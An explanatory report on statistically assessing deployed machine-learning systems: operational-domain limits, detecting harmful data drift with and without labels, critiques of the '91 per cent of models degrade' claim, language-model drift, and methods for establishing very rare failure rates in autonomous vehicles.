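In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) argue that a past record can be used to predict failures only under strict conditions. The usual assumptions of independent failures and a constant failure rate must hold, and somebody must detect every failure. They also require the distribution of inputs in future use to be identical to that in the record, because one new input could, for example, switch the software into a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its job.

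An emergency shutdown device in a nuclear reactor can come close to meeting these conditions. It returns to the same starting state after each use, and the industry has decades of experience with the environment it operates in. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software-based protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,000 demands without a failure, or about 4,600 for 99 per cent confidence.

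The grid classifier meets the independence condition if it judges each window of readings separately. The other conditions are harder to meet, because the utility will not learn of every missed fault and drift changes the inputs. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) limits its results for self-driving cars to the periods between significant software updates or changes in the surroundings, unless engineers extend the model to allow for drift.

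An open-ended system may have no single distribution of inputs. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) argues that a language model's reliability depends on what each user asks and what that user counts as a failure. The same model may fail at very different rates for a pharmacist who asks about doses and a pupil who asks for rhymes, and an average over all users may be wrong for both.

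*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) deals with uncertain use by dividing requests into kinds, assessing the failure rate for each kind and giving its share of use as a range. In the standard form of the statistical model it adopts, if *m* of *M* logged requests are of one kind, that kind's share lies between

m / (M + s) and (m + s) / (M + s)

where *s* sets how cautious the estimate is. Suppose that *s* is 2 and that one of a pharmacist's 50 logged requests concerned a child's dose. The share of such requests is then between 2 and 6 per cent. A kind of request that has not yet appeared in the log could still make up almost 4 per cent. This is a sensible allowance for a short log, but it works only for kinds of request that somebody has thought to list. Users of an open-ended assistant will sooner or later ask for something that is on nobody's list.

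### How often a system leaves its domain

A narrower domain should contain fewer surprises, and some restrictions remove the need for an estimate. If the utility installs the classifier only on lines over clay, it can check the boundary on a map and does not need to know how well the classifier works on sand. Limiting what the system can do may be more reliable than limiting where it is used. A classifier that cannot reconnect the supply cannot re-energise a fallen line, however much its inputs drift.

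Other boundaries are outside the utility's control. Humidity can rise past the permitted level while the classifier is running. Let *q* be the share of cases in which the system is still in use outside its domain, and let p_in and p_out be its failure probabilities inside and outside. Then

P(failure) = (1 − q) p_in + q p_out

Suppose that tests support a p_in of 0.001, and that 1 per cent of cases fall outside the domain. If nobody has tested the system there, p_out could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall failure probability could be between about 0.001 and 0.011. To keep the worst case below 0.002, the utility would have to keep *q* to about 0.1 per cent. The utility would then need to estimate how often the classifier is used in unfamiliar conditions, but no longer how well it performs in them.

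That may be much easier, because weather stations have long records of humidity, which the utility can use without waiting for a power line to fall. But the records don't help with a condition that nobody thought to include in the definition of the domain. Limits on the inputs also don't protect against concept drift. If the utility decides that a faint leakage current is dangerous after all, every reading may still be within those limits.

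Deciding where to restrict use also takes evidence about failures. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, define a domain for a self-parking car, with measurable limits on conditions such as rain, fog and speed. They refine the limits with rules that software learns from simulated drives. In certain light and fog, one rule puts the car outside its domain at any speed above 43.79 km/h. Another puts it inside at speeds above 56.64 km/h if no more than 1.84 centimetres of rain fall per hour, so the two rules contradict each other at 60 km/h in that light and fog when it isn't raining. Applying the first rule only up to 56.64 km/h might resolve this, but then the car would oddly be fit to drive at 60 km/h and unfit at 50. The simulated drives were probably a poor basis for that boundary.

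While the car is moving, their method also calculates how likely the car's obstacle detector is to behave correctly in the current conditions, and how uncertain that figure is. They want this probability even inside a carefully defined domain.

Restricting a system can create risks, because people or other equipment have to do its work outside the domain. If a hospital stops using the skin classifier for patients with darker skin, their doctors will diagnose them without it, and may miss more cancers or fewer. If the utility doesn't use its classifier on sandy ground, the lines there will depend on traditional protection, which can miss the same weak currents. To find out whether the restriction reduces the risk of fire, the utility has to compare how often the classifier and traditional protection miss faults on sand.

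## Can the harm from data drift be measured while a system is running?

An operator who keeps checking a random sample of a running system's outputs against the correct answers can measure how much its error rate has risen. Without the correct answers, software can detect that the inputs have changed, but it can estimate the new error rate only by assuming something about how the data changed. The usual assumption is that, for any given input, the likelihood of each answer being correct has stayed the same. The inputs alone can't confirm this. To estimate harm from the error rate, the operator also needs the later steps of a risk model, such as how often a missed fault starts a fire.

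*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of published and informal practice, describes the same trade-off. Methods that track errors detect a drop in performance directly but need labels, while methods that compare distributions work without labels but may detect changes that do not affect performance.

### Comparing new inputs with old ones

A two-sample test asks whether two sets of data could plausibly have come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical input, such as the age of a hospital's patients. For each age *x*, it takes the share of patients aged *x* or younger in the old data, F_old(x), and in the new data, F_new(x), and finds the largest gap:

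D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|, over all values of *x*

If 40 per cent of the old patients were under 50 but only 25 per cent of the new ones are, and the gap is no wider at any other age cutoff, D is 0.15. With 1,000 patients in each set, chance alone would produce a gap above about 0.06 only 5 per cent of the time. With 100,000 in each set, that threshold falls to about 0.006. A large hospital group could therefore get an alarm for a shift of less than one percentage point, which might not change the error rate noticeably.

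The test examines one input at a time, so it can miss a change in how inputs combine. High voltage and high current might each occur in half of a utility's readings, at first always together and later never together. Neither input's own distribution would have changed. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. An engineer chooses a function *k*, called a kernel, that is close to 1 for two similar cases and close to 0 for two very different ones. Then

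MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set but only 0.4 between them, the result is 0.4. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Software estimates how large a value chance could produce by repeatedly pooling the two sets, splitting them at random and recalculating.

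Banks have long used a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI), to check whether the people applying for loans have changed. An analyst divides the cases into bins and compares each bin's share of the old data, p_i, with its share of the new data, q_i:

PSI = Σ (q_i − p_i) ln(q_i / p_i)

The index is zero when the shares are the same. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means a small shift and one above 0.25 means a large one. This rule doesn't account for the sample size or the model's errors.

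### The same index with and without harm

Take a hospital model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. It is wrong for 2 per cent of younger patients (group A) and 12 per cent of older ones (group B). At first 90 per cent of patients are in group A, but after a care home opens nearby, the share falls to 60 per cent. The error rate doubles:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 12% = 6%

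The index is

PSI = (0.6 − 0.9) ln(0.6/0.9) + (0.4 − 0.1) ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.12 + 0.42 ≈ 0.54

This is well above 0.25, so the hospital would rightly investigate. The table shows the index for other changes.

| What changes | PSI | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A falls from 90% to 60% of patients | 0.54 | 3% | 6% |
| The same, but the model is wrong for 3% of both groups | 0.54 | 3% | 3% |
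| Group A rises from 60% to 90% of patients | 0.54 | 6% | 3% |
| The mix stays at 90/10, but group A's error rises from 2% to 8% | 0 | 3% | 8.4% |

The index has the same value whether the error rate doubles, halves or does not change. It is zero in the worst case, which could arise if a new illness killed patients whose records looked healthy.

*Robust Estimation of Loss-Based Measures of Model Performance under Covariate Shift* (2022) calls inputs "prediction error modifiers" if they are associated with the size of a model's errors, as age is in this example. If the relation between inputs and correct answers is stable, a change in the mix of patients matters only when it involves these inputs. A hospital that monitored only them would therefore get fewer pointless alarms than if it monitored everything it records, but it would still miss the case in the last row.

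### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every change

Two hospitals could use the same model and receive patients with identical records, yet have different outcomes. In the first, outcomes follow the old pattern, while in the second the new illness has arrived and the error rate is 8.4 per cent. A monitor that uses only the records and the model's predictions has the same information in both, so it must raise alarms equally often. If its false-alarm rate is 5 per cent in the first hospital, it has a 5 per cent chance of detecting the problem in the second. Collecting a million more records without outcomes would not improve that chance.

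Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. Determining it also requires assumptions about how the data changed that leave only one possible P(y|x), the probability that each answer is correct for a given input.

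They also show that it is not enough to know that the change is either covariate shift or label shift. In an invented example, half of a hospital's patients have an infection. A blood marker is high in 90 per cent of infected patients and 30 per cent of the others. The model predicts infection whenever the marker is high, and is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Later, the share of patients with a high marker rises from 60 to 78 per cent.

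If infections have become more common but affect the marker as before (label shift), 80 per cent of patients are now infected and the error rate has fallen to 14 per cent. If patients with a given marker level are still as likely to be infected as before (covariate shift), the error rate has risen to about 22 per cent. The blood results are identical in both cases, so the hospital has to test some patients for the infection itself to find out which is true.

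Other assumptions can also make it possible to estimate a model's performance. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) gives a method that allows the labels and a few of the inputs to change together. Anyone who uses it has to justify assuming that everything else stayed fixed.

### Estimating the error rate from old labels

Importance weighting reuses old cases whose correct answers are known, and gives more weight to those that have become more common. The weight of an input is w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x), and the estimated error rate is

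(1/n) Σ w(x_i) 1[f(x_i) ≠ y_i]

where the bracketed term counts 1 if the model *f* was wrong about case *i* and 0 if it was right. In the care-home example, younger patients get a weight of 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67, and older ones a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The estimate is 6 per cent, which is correct.

The weights also magnify the effect of chance on the estimate. If only 100 of the hospital's 1,000 old cases involve older patients, and the model was wrong about 12 of those 100, a 95 per cent confidence interval for older patients' error rate runs from about 6 to 20 per cent. The estimate for all patients could then be anywhere from about 4 to 9 per cent, even if the hospital knew the younger patients' rate exactly.

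The method assumes that P(y|x) has not changed and that every kind of new patient also appears in the old data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses the further problem that a population change and a data quality fault can happen together. If a laboratory starts reporting a blood test in different units, the records change although the patients do not, and the method will wrongly weight the records as if the population had changed.

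A second approach uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its own answer. Garg and colleagues propose a method called average thresholded confidence. On old labelled data, they find the confidence level below which the share of cases equals the error rate. If the model was wrong about 3 per cent of old cases, and 3 per cent had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 7 per cent of new cases fall below it, the estimated error rate is 7 per cent. (Their best version replaces the top probability with a score based on all the model's probabilities.)

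A third approach is to train the same model twice from different random starting points and use the share of new cases on which the two copies disagree as the estimate. Garg and colleagues compared all three approaches on sets of images and text whose labels they kept for checking. The table shows the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points. Their version of importance weighting calculated the weights from the model's confidence alone.

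| New data | Importance weighting | Disagreement of two copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet pictures from new sources | 6.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, same varieties as in training | 11.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new varieties | 27.0 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new varieties | 31.5 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

Thresholded confidence was the most accurate method in every row, and on familiar material it may be good enough to guide a decision. On new varieties, such as dog breeds missing from the training data, its average gap was 11 to 18 points. A hospital would especially want an estimate for an unfamiliar group of patients, but one that rough could not detect a rise from 3 to 6 per cent.

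*FMMO* (2026) points out that a confidence-based estimate can indicate that performance is getting worse, but not why or which groups the decline affects.

### Alarms from disagreement

Some monitors are designed only to raise an alarm when a change is harmful, not to estimate the error rate. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes one, D3M, which works in three steps.

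One monitor uses a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible predictions for each case instead of a single one. Software can draw many alternative sets of answers from this range. For each batch of old cases kept out of training, it finds the set that disagrees most with the model's main answers and records the share of cases on which they disagree. It then does the same for each batch of new cases, and raises an alarm if the disagreement is higher than in, for example, 90 per cent of the old batches. If that threshold is 14 per cent, a new batch with 20 per cent disagreement raises the alarm. The monitor needs no new labels, and it doesn't need the training data once the system is running, which matters to hospitals that may not keep patients' records on every device.

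Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on changes known to reduce accuracy, with the false-alarm rate set at 10 per cent. The table shows the share of harmful changes detected from batches of 50 cases. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that retrains models while the system is in use. The classifier test trains a separate model to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Data | D3M | Detectron | MMD | Classifier test |
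|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 69% | 82% | 27% | 98% |
| Newly collected small photographs | 74% | 83% | 5% | 4% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 99% | 96% | 69% | 59% |

D3M did much better than MMD on all three, but no method was best throughout. D3M's results on the heart records varied widely, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. With batches of 20 heart patients, it detected only 25 per cent of the changes, while Detectron detected 57 per cent, so Nguyen and colleagues overstate D3M's performance when they call it comparable to the best methods at every batch size.

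D3M's mathematical guarantees cover only cases where the rule linking inputs to correct answers stays the same, which excludes concept drift. Even in those cases, D3M can provably fail. If the alternative answers can disagree with the main model at least as much on old cases as on new ones, the chance of detecting harm is only on the order of the false-alarm rate, however many new cases are checked. This failure is less likely when the main model is more accurate.

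Newer monitors have similar limits. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) presents one for models pre-trained to make predictions from tables of data. It matched or outperformed 15 other methods on harmful changes in 14 datasets, but it also reacted to some harmless changes. The paper's theory implies that a monitor of this type cannot perfectly separate harmful changes from harmless ones. The monitor does not cover pure label shift or concept shift.

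### Adding a small number of new labels

Collecting a modest number of new labels avoids most of these assumptions. Suppose the hospital checks 300 random predictions against what happened to the patients. It would expect 9 errors at an error rate of 3 per cent and 18 at 6 per cent. If it investigates whenever it finds 15 or more, it has about a 4 per cent chance of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing that the rate has doubled. This also works for concept drift, because the hospital is counting actual errors.

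If it repeats the test on 300 new patients every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises to almost 90 per cent. Sequential monitoring limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, no matter how often the operator looks. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, build on a sequential method that Podkopaev and Ramdas published in 2022. It raises an alarm at time *t* when

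L_t > U_0 + ε

U_0 is an upper confidence limit for the error rate before deployment, and ε is the increase the operator will tolerate. L_t is a lower confidence limit for the average error rate since deployment, calculated to hold at all times simultaneously. If U_0 is wrong with probability at most δ_S, and L_t is ever wrong with probability at most δ_T, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T.

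The choice of limits strongly affects how large a rise in errors must be to trigger an alarm. Hoeffding's inequality, a simple formula, adds √(ln(1/δ_S) / 2n) to the observed rate. If the hospital saw 3 per cent errors in 1,000 patients and set δ_S at 0.05, U_0 would be 6.9 per cent, so a rise to 6 per cent would probably never trigger an alarm. An exact binomial limit for the same data is about 4 per cent.

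Averaging since deployment also delays detection. If the model runs at 3 per cent for 200 days and then jumps to 6, the average takes another 100 days to pass 4 per cent. Zhang and colleagues chose this average because they want to detect lasting deterioration. An operator who needs to know about a sudden failure would need a different test.

Their own contribution is to get more out of each true label by adding substitute labels, which a second model produces for cases that nobody has checked. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

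(share of unchecked cases where the system disagrees with the substitute label)
\+ (share of checked cases where it disagrees with the true label)
− (share of checked cases where it disagrees with the substitute label)

If the three shares are 5, 6 and 4 per cent, the estimate is 7 per cent. In the checked cases, the substitute labels miss two percentage points of errors, so the formula adds them back. This correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor. A good second model makes the estimate less variable, and the software can adjust how much it relies on that model based on how well the model has done so far.

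Zhang and colleagues tested the method on images that gradually became noisier, with one true label and 15 unchecked images at each step. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, while a monitor that used only the true labels raised one at step 800. A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm. The substitute labels therefore cut the delay from 200 steps to about 160, which is useful but modest. The researchers allowed up to a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make the alarm later.

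The guarantee holds for any kind of drift and any second model. Although it is described as assumption-free, it requires that the true labels be correct and come from a random sample of current cases. If doctors check only the predictions that look odd to them, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Labels that arrive late

The outcome of a 14-day prediction takes up to 14 days to appear. If the hospital admits 50 patients a day and the error rate doubles overnight, it will admit 700 patients before the first one's outcome is complete. Collecting 300 outcomes takes another six days. By then the model has made about 60 errors in 1,000 predictions instead of 30.

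The first outcomes to arrive are also unrepresentative. The hospital learns of a death on the day it happens, but can record a patient as a survivor only after the full 14 days. An analyst who uses every available label will therefore overestimate the death rate. The simplest remedy is to include only patients admitted at least 14 days ago, which reduces this bias but doesn't shorten the wait for results.

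An operator might combine these older labels with today's unlabelled cases, using the correction that Zhang and colleagues apply, but the resulting confidence intervals can be unreliable. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) reports an experiment with images in which intervals of this type were no longer reliable when the labelled images came from a different distribution than the unlabelled ones. Weighting the labelled images to match the unlabelled distribution made the intervals reliable again, but this remedy also assumes that P(y|x) has not changed.

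When events are rare, labels accumulate slowly even if each one arrives promptly. If the grid classifier's misses doubled from four a year to eight, the utility might need a year to notice.

### Labels that the system changes

A system can also change the outcomes people use to judge it. Suppose the hospital model flags 100 patients, of whom 60 would die without extra treatment. Doctors treat them all and save 20. The records then show 40 deaths, so the share of correct warnings seems to be 40 per cent instead of 60. The model looks less accurate as the treatment gets better, and retraining it on these records would teach it to underestimate the risk to such patients.

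To correct for this, analysts have to estimate what would have happened without the warning. They could withhold warnings from a random group of patients, but a hospital could hardly justify that if it believes the warnings save lives. They can also run the model in shadow mode before launch to collect outcomes the model has not influenced, but this data becomes outdated as patients and treatments change.

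In other cases the system's decision determines whether anyone learns the correct answer. A bank finds out whether people repay loans only if it lends to them. A crew that responds to the grid classifier's alarms soon finds the false ones, but nobody checks when the classifier raises no alarm.

Checking a random sample of the silent windows would remove this bias, but it can take a lot of work. If one measurement window in 1,000 contains a fault and the classifier misses 10 per cent of faults, crews would have to check about 9,900 silent windows, on average, to find one missed fault. The utility would learn more by staging faults or by checking mainly the windows that came close to triggering an alarm, as long as it records how it chose them and weights the results accordingly.

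### Where the 91 per cent figure comes from

The claim that 91 per cent of machine-learning models degrade over time is widely repeated. *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* (2023), a blog post by NannyML, a company that makes monitoring tools, helped to popularise it. The figure describes the models in one experiment, as the post's first sentence correctly states, but the headline applies it to models in general.

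The experiment is by Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They combined four standard types of model with 32 sets of old records, which gave 128 pairs. The models predicted temperature and humidity in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient facilities, flight delays at 15 American airports and the prices of 11 shares. In 20,000 simulated deployments, the researchers trained a model on one year of data, tested it at a random later date and calculated

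E_rel = mean squared error at the later date / mean squared error at training time

They report that performance degraded over time in 91 per cent of the 128 pairs, but do not say how large or lasting a rise in error had to be to count as degradation. In a separate calculation, they treat a model as accurate while E_rel is below 2, which allows the typical error to grow by about 40 per cent.

The figure does not measure the proportion of deployed AI systems that become unsafe. All the models predicted quantities, so it is not direct evidence about classifiers such as a fault detector. Airports and company shares account for 26 of the 32 datasets, and delays at different airports tend to rise and fall together, so the 128 pairs provide much less independent evidence than 128 unrelated pairs would. The simulated operators also never retrained a model after launch.

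Vela and colleagues argue that "AI ageing" is separate from drift, because the models deteriorated even though the data showed no abrupt changes. This argument is weak, because a fixed model's expected error would stay the same if the joint distribution of inputs and correct answers did. They found no sudden jumps in the predicted quantity, but its relationship to the inputs could still have changed gradually.

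Models deteriorate in very different ways. On the same weather data, one type of model stayed accurate for years, while a neural network worked well for about a year and then quickly became much worse. Some errors rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, so a model could be worse six months after training than after twelve. A fixed retraining date would therefore be too late for some models and unnecessary for others.

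### How fast medical models deteriorate

The results from the hospital data that Nguyen and colleagues used are less alarming. They trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then tested it on each later half-year. Its performance dropped little or not at all. When they instead trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on groups with increasing shares of older patients, performance fell clearly. In this dataset, the change in patients' ages did more damage than the passage of time. D3M correctly raised few alarms in the first case and detected the harmful change in the second.

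One dataset cannot show how often medical AI deteriorates, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has been looking for better evidence. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers evaluate many AI-enabled devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict how a device will behave as clinical practice and patients change. The FDA asked for methods already used at scale in clinics and supported by real-world evidence. It also asked what should trigger a closer assessment, and how organisations define and respond to a decline in performance.

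The FDA was asking these basic questions about devices that doctors already use. Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA stressed that the request was neither draft nor final guidance. The request treats "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" as names for the same thing. Manufacturers should distinguish between them, because detecting concept drift reliably requires new labels.

### What practitioners say they lack

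NIST found similar gaps outside medicine. Its report AI 800-4, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. One participant asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline before launch, and how large a deviation should trigger action.

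Participants also lacked reliable correct answers to compare outputs with, and said that tracking performance over long periods takes considerable effort. These are expert opinions rather than survey results, so they do not show what share of organisations monitor their systems well. They do suggest that organisations often lack something more basic than a better statistical test. For example, a hospital that never measured its model's error rate before launch has no U_0 to put into a sequential monitor.

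### What differs for language models

A language model can drift even if its users don't change, because its provider may update it. Tech Brew's *Why AI models might degrade over time* (2025) cites a 2023 preprint by researchers at Berkeley and Stanford, who found significant changes in how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 performed on tasks such as writing code and answering medical licensing questions. An operator can detect such changes by asking the model the same questions every day. If the scores fall, the cause must be the model or its settings, since the questions have not changed. This test doesn't cover new kinds of questions that users have started to ask.

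Chance also affects the scores more, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. The operator has to repeat each question several times before treating a lower score as evidence of a change.

Deciding what counts as an error is harder. A 14-day survival prediction is either right or wrong, but a contract can be summarized acceptably in many ways, and a summary can still get one important detail wrong. Asking users about errors is unreliable. A participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops warned that people tend to ignore automatic surveys unless they are unhappy, so the replies would overstate the error rate. Checking users' conversations for errors can also invade their privacy.

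Developers often use a second language model as a judge. Zhang and colleagues tested this with their prediction-powered monitor, again with one true label at each step. They monitored a small model that answered questions, and from step 200 they added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 530 with true labels alone. With a judge, it came on average at step 528 for the weakest and step 461 for the strongest, GPT-4.1. When they adjusted how much the monitor relied on the judge, it came at steps 509 and 450 respectively.

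A good judge therefore helped, but the monitor still took about 170 steps to react after the limit was passed, and it needed a true label at each step. The test used questions with known answers, from sources such as medical exams. For an assistant that writes letters or plans a week's work, people would first have to agree on what counts as an error, and then pay someone qualified to look for errors in a random sample of the assistant's work.

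## Can very rare failures be given a probability?

By the zero-failure formula, a manufacturer would need about 300 million kilometres of driving without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars have at most one per 100 million kilometres. A hundred test cars averaging 50 kilometres an hour, day and night, would take almost seven years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet could cover it in about a year at its 2026 pace, but the software would probably change during that time.

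Engineers can support a claim of a lower failure rate than they can test directly, but only by adding an assumption, such as that two sensors fail independently or that a simulator contains every important situation. These assumptions are easier to check for a failure somebody has described than for one nobody has thought of.

### What testing alone cannot establish

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of testing for software on which lives depend. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered failure rates as low as one in a billion hours. Supporting that rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 340,000 years of testing on one machine. They also examined a popular remedy, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the versions vote. This works well if the versions fail independently,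 but showing that two versions almost never fail together would take about as long as testing the low failure rate directly.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose an engineer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees *t* hours of operation without a failure. The chance of another *s* hours without one is

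t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore only 50 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance, the engineer would need to have seen 99,000 hours without a failure. Neither result depends on how the software was written, so both also apply to neural networks.

### Ten ways to shorten a road test

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten approaches to reducing the distance that test cars must drive.

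| Approach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Allow for dangerous events that cause no harm | The probability of harm needs its own evidence |
| Split the event into a trigger and a failure | Figures from an older system may not fit the new one |
| Rely on redundant channels | The channels may share a weakness |
| Accept less confidence or a smaller safety margin | More unsafe systems pass |
| Check the results continuously under a sequential rule | The usual guarantee requires strict settings |
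| Include earlier evidence in a Bayesian calculation | No standard method converts experience into numbers |
| Drive on unusually difficult routes | Nobody has shown how to convert the results to ordinary driving |
| Extrapolate from near misses | The answer depends on how engineers measure nearness |
| Adapt old recordings to new sensors | No published method shows that the adapted data are valid |
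| Test a selected set of scenarios | Nobody has agreed how much coverage is enough |

They concluded that none of these can fully replace field testing. They described their ratings as subjective, and they included lower confidence only for completeness, because they found no paper that recommends it. Engineers can combine several approaches, but then they rely on several assumptions.

### Splitting the event into a trigger and a failure

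Suppose the dangerous event is a car hitting an object in its lane because it detects the object too late. This can happen only when there is an object in the lane, so

rate of dangerous events = rate of triggers × P(failure | trigger)

Engineers can estimate the two terms separately by counting objects on ordinary roads, where objects are far more common than collisions, and testing detection on a track.

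Each estimate has its own chance of being wrong. If the upper limit for the trigger rate is too low with probability at most α₁, and the upper limit for the failure probability is too low with probability at most α₂, the chance that at least one of them is too low is at most α₁ + α₂. The product of the two limits is therefore a valid upper limit with a confidence of at least

1 − (α₁ + α₂)

To keep 95 per cent confidence overall, the engineers can set both allowances at 0.025. Suppose their cars drive 10 million kilometres and meet 100 objects. The upper limit for the trigger rate is then about one object per 82,000 kilometres. To stay below one collision per 100 million kilometres, the car may miss at most about one object in 1,200. By the zero-failure formula, the engineers need about 4,500 objects without a miss to show this. That is a lot of work, but much less than driving 300 million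 kilometres.

The saving depends on whether the objects on the track are as hard to detect as those on the road. If the engineers test with cardboard boxes but the road has strips of black tyre, the calculation is correct only for boxes. Betschinske and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with unintended braking. A braking system wrongly predicts collisions more often than it brakes for them, so engineers can count the false predictions and estimate how often one leads to braking. They could base that estimate on recordings made with an earlier system, but they would have to show that the new system produces the same mix of false predictions on both sets of data.

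What happens after the event can be split up in a similar way. Suppose that when a car brakes for no reason, another car is close behind 20 per cent of the time, its driver cannot avoid a collision in half of those cases, and one collision in ten injures somebody. Only 1 per cent of false brakings then cause an injury, so a limit of one injury per 100 million kilometres allows one false braking per million, and the test needs only 3 million kilometres. But if each of the three probabilities is twice as high as assumed, a car that just meets the false-braking limit will cause injuries at eight times the rate the manufacturer intended.

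### Redundant sensors and earlier evidence

If the car brakes when either its camera or its radar detects the object, and the two fail independently, each is allowed to miss about one object in 35 instead of one in 1,200. Testing on about 150 objects without a miss by either sensor would then be enough.

Now suppose that one object in 500 is invisible to both sensors. The car then misses at least that share of objects, more than twice the permitted rate, but a test set of 150 objects has about a 74 per cent chance of containing none that both sensors miss. Betschinske and colleagues note that a fully independent second channel for a whole function, such as emergency braking, is usually neither affordable nor desirable, so this approach suits parts of a system better than the whole.

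Bayesian calculations start from a prior, a distribution that describes engineers' beliefs about the failure rate before the test. With a flat prior, which treats every rate as equally plausible, the car must still drive 300 million kilometres to reach a 95 per cent probability that its rate is acceptable. Jeffreys' prior, a widely used alternative, puts more weight on rates near zero and requires only about 192 million. Statisticians commonly use both to express ignorance, so a manufacturer could shorten the test by more than a third just by choosing Jeffreys' prior. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior for this reason.

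A prior can also include real experience. If the previous model drove 200 million kilometres without a fatal crash and the manufacturer counts all of them, the new model needs only 100 million more. Counting them in full assumes that the two models have the same crash rate, which is part of what the test was meant to measure.

### Near misses and simulated crashes

Extreme value analysis estimates how often crashes happen from near misses, which are more common. Engineers measure how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend that curve to zero. The method relies on the mathematical result that, under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of only three families of curves.

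Suppose that two vehicles pass through the same spot less than 1.0 second apart once per 1,000 kilometres, and less than 0.8 seconds apart once per 10,000. If every further 0.2 seconds makes the event ten times rarer, the gap reaches zero, in a crash, once per 100 million kilometres. If the true factor is eight instead of ten, crashes are about three times as frequent. In research that Betschinske and colleagues review, this kind of analysis gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving than a zero-failure test, but the result was sensitive to the measure of closeness. The method also cannot predict a crash that no near misses precede, as when a car never detects a pedestrian.

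Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in a test and then corrects for this with the same kind of weights that an analyst can apply to old labelled cases. If *p*(x) is the probability of a situation in real use and *q*(x) is its probability in the test, the estimated failure rate is

(1/n) Σ [p(x_i) / q(x_i)] 1_f(x_i)

where 1_f(x_i) is again 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose another car cuts in dangerously in one encounter in 100,000, and engineers program a simulator to make this happen in one encounter in ten. In 10,000 simulated encounters there are 1,000 cut-ins, and the car crashes in five. Each crash counts as only 1/10,000 of a crash, so the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per encounter. Without the adjustment, the simulator would need about 20 million encounters to produce one such crash.

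The correction depends on an accurate figure for real traffic. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as the engineers think, so are the crashes they cause. Simulated sensors, weather and vehicles also differ from real ones. And if the test gives a situation no chance of occurring, weighting the results cannot account for it.

### Proving that the residual risk is below a limit

He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, propose a way to include such errors in the calculation. They are concerned with AI systems that control a physical machine, such as a car or a robot. Proving that such a machine is safe in every possible situation is impractical, and results from a simulator carry no guarantee. They therefore want a proof that the residual risk, averaged over all situations, is below a stated limit θ. (In their main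 formula this "risk" is a failure rate, so it doesn't include severity.)

Engineers first identify a set of situations in which they can prove mathematically that the machine never fails. For everything else, it is enough to show that

failure rate in simulation + sampling error + system error + environment error < θ

The sampling error arises because the engineers run only a limited number of simulations. The system error measures how the simulated machine's behaviour differs from the real one's, and the environment error does the same for its surroundings. He and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient by adding up the largest possible differences.

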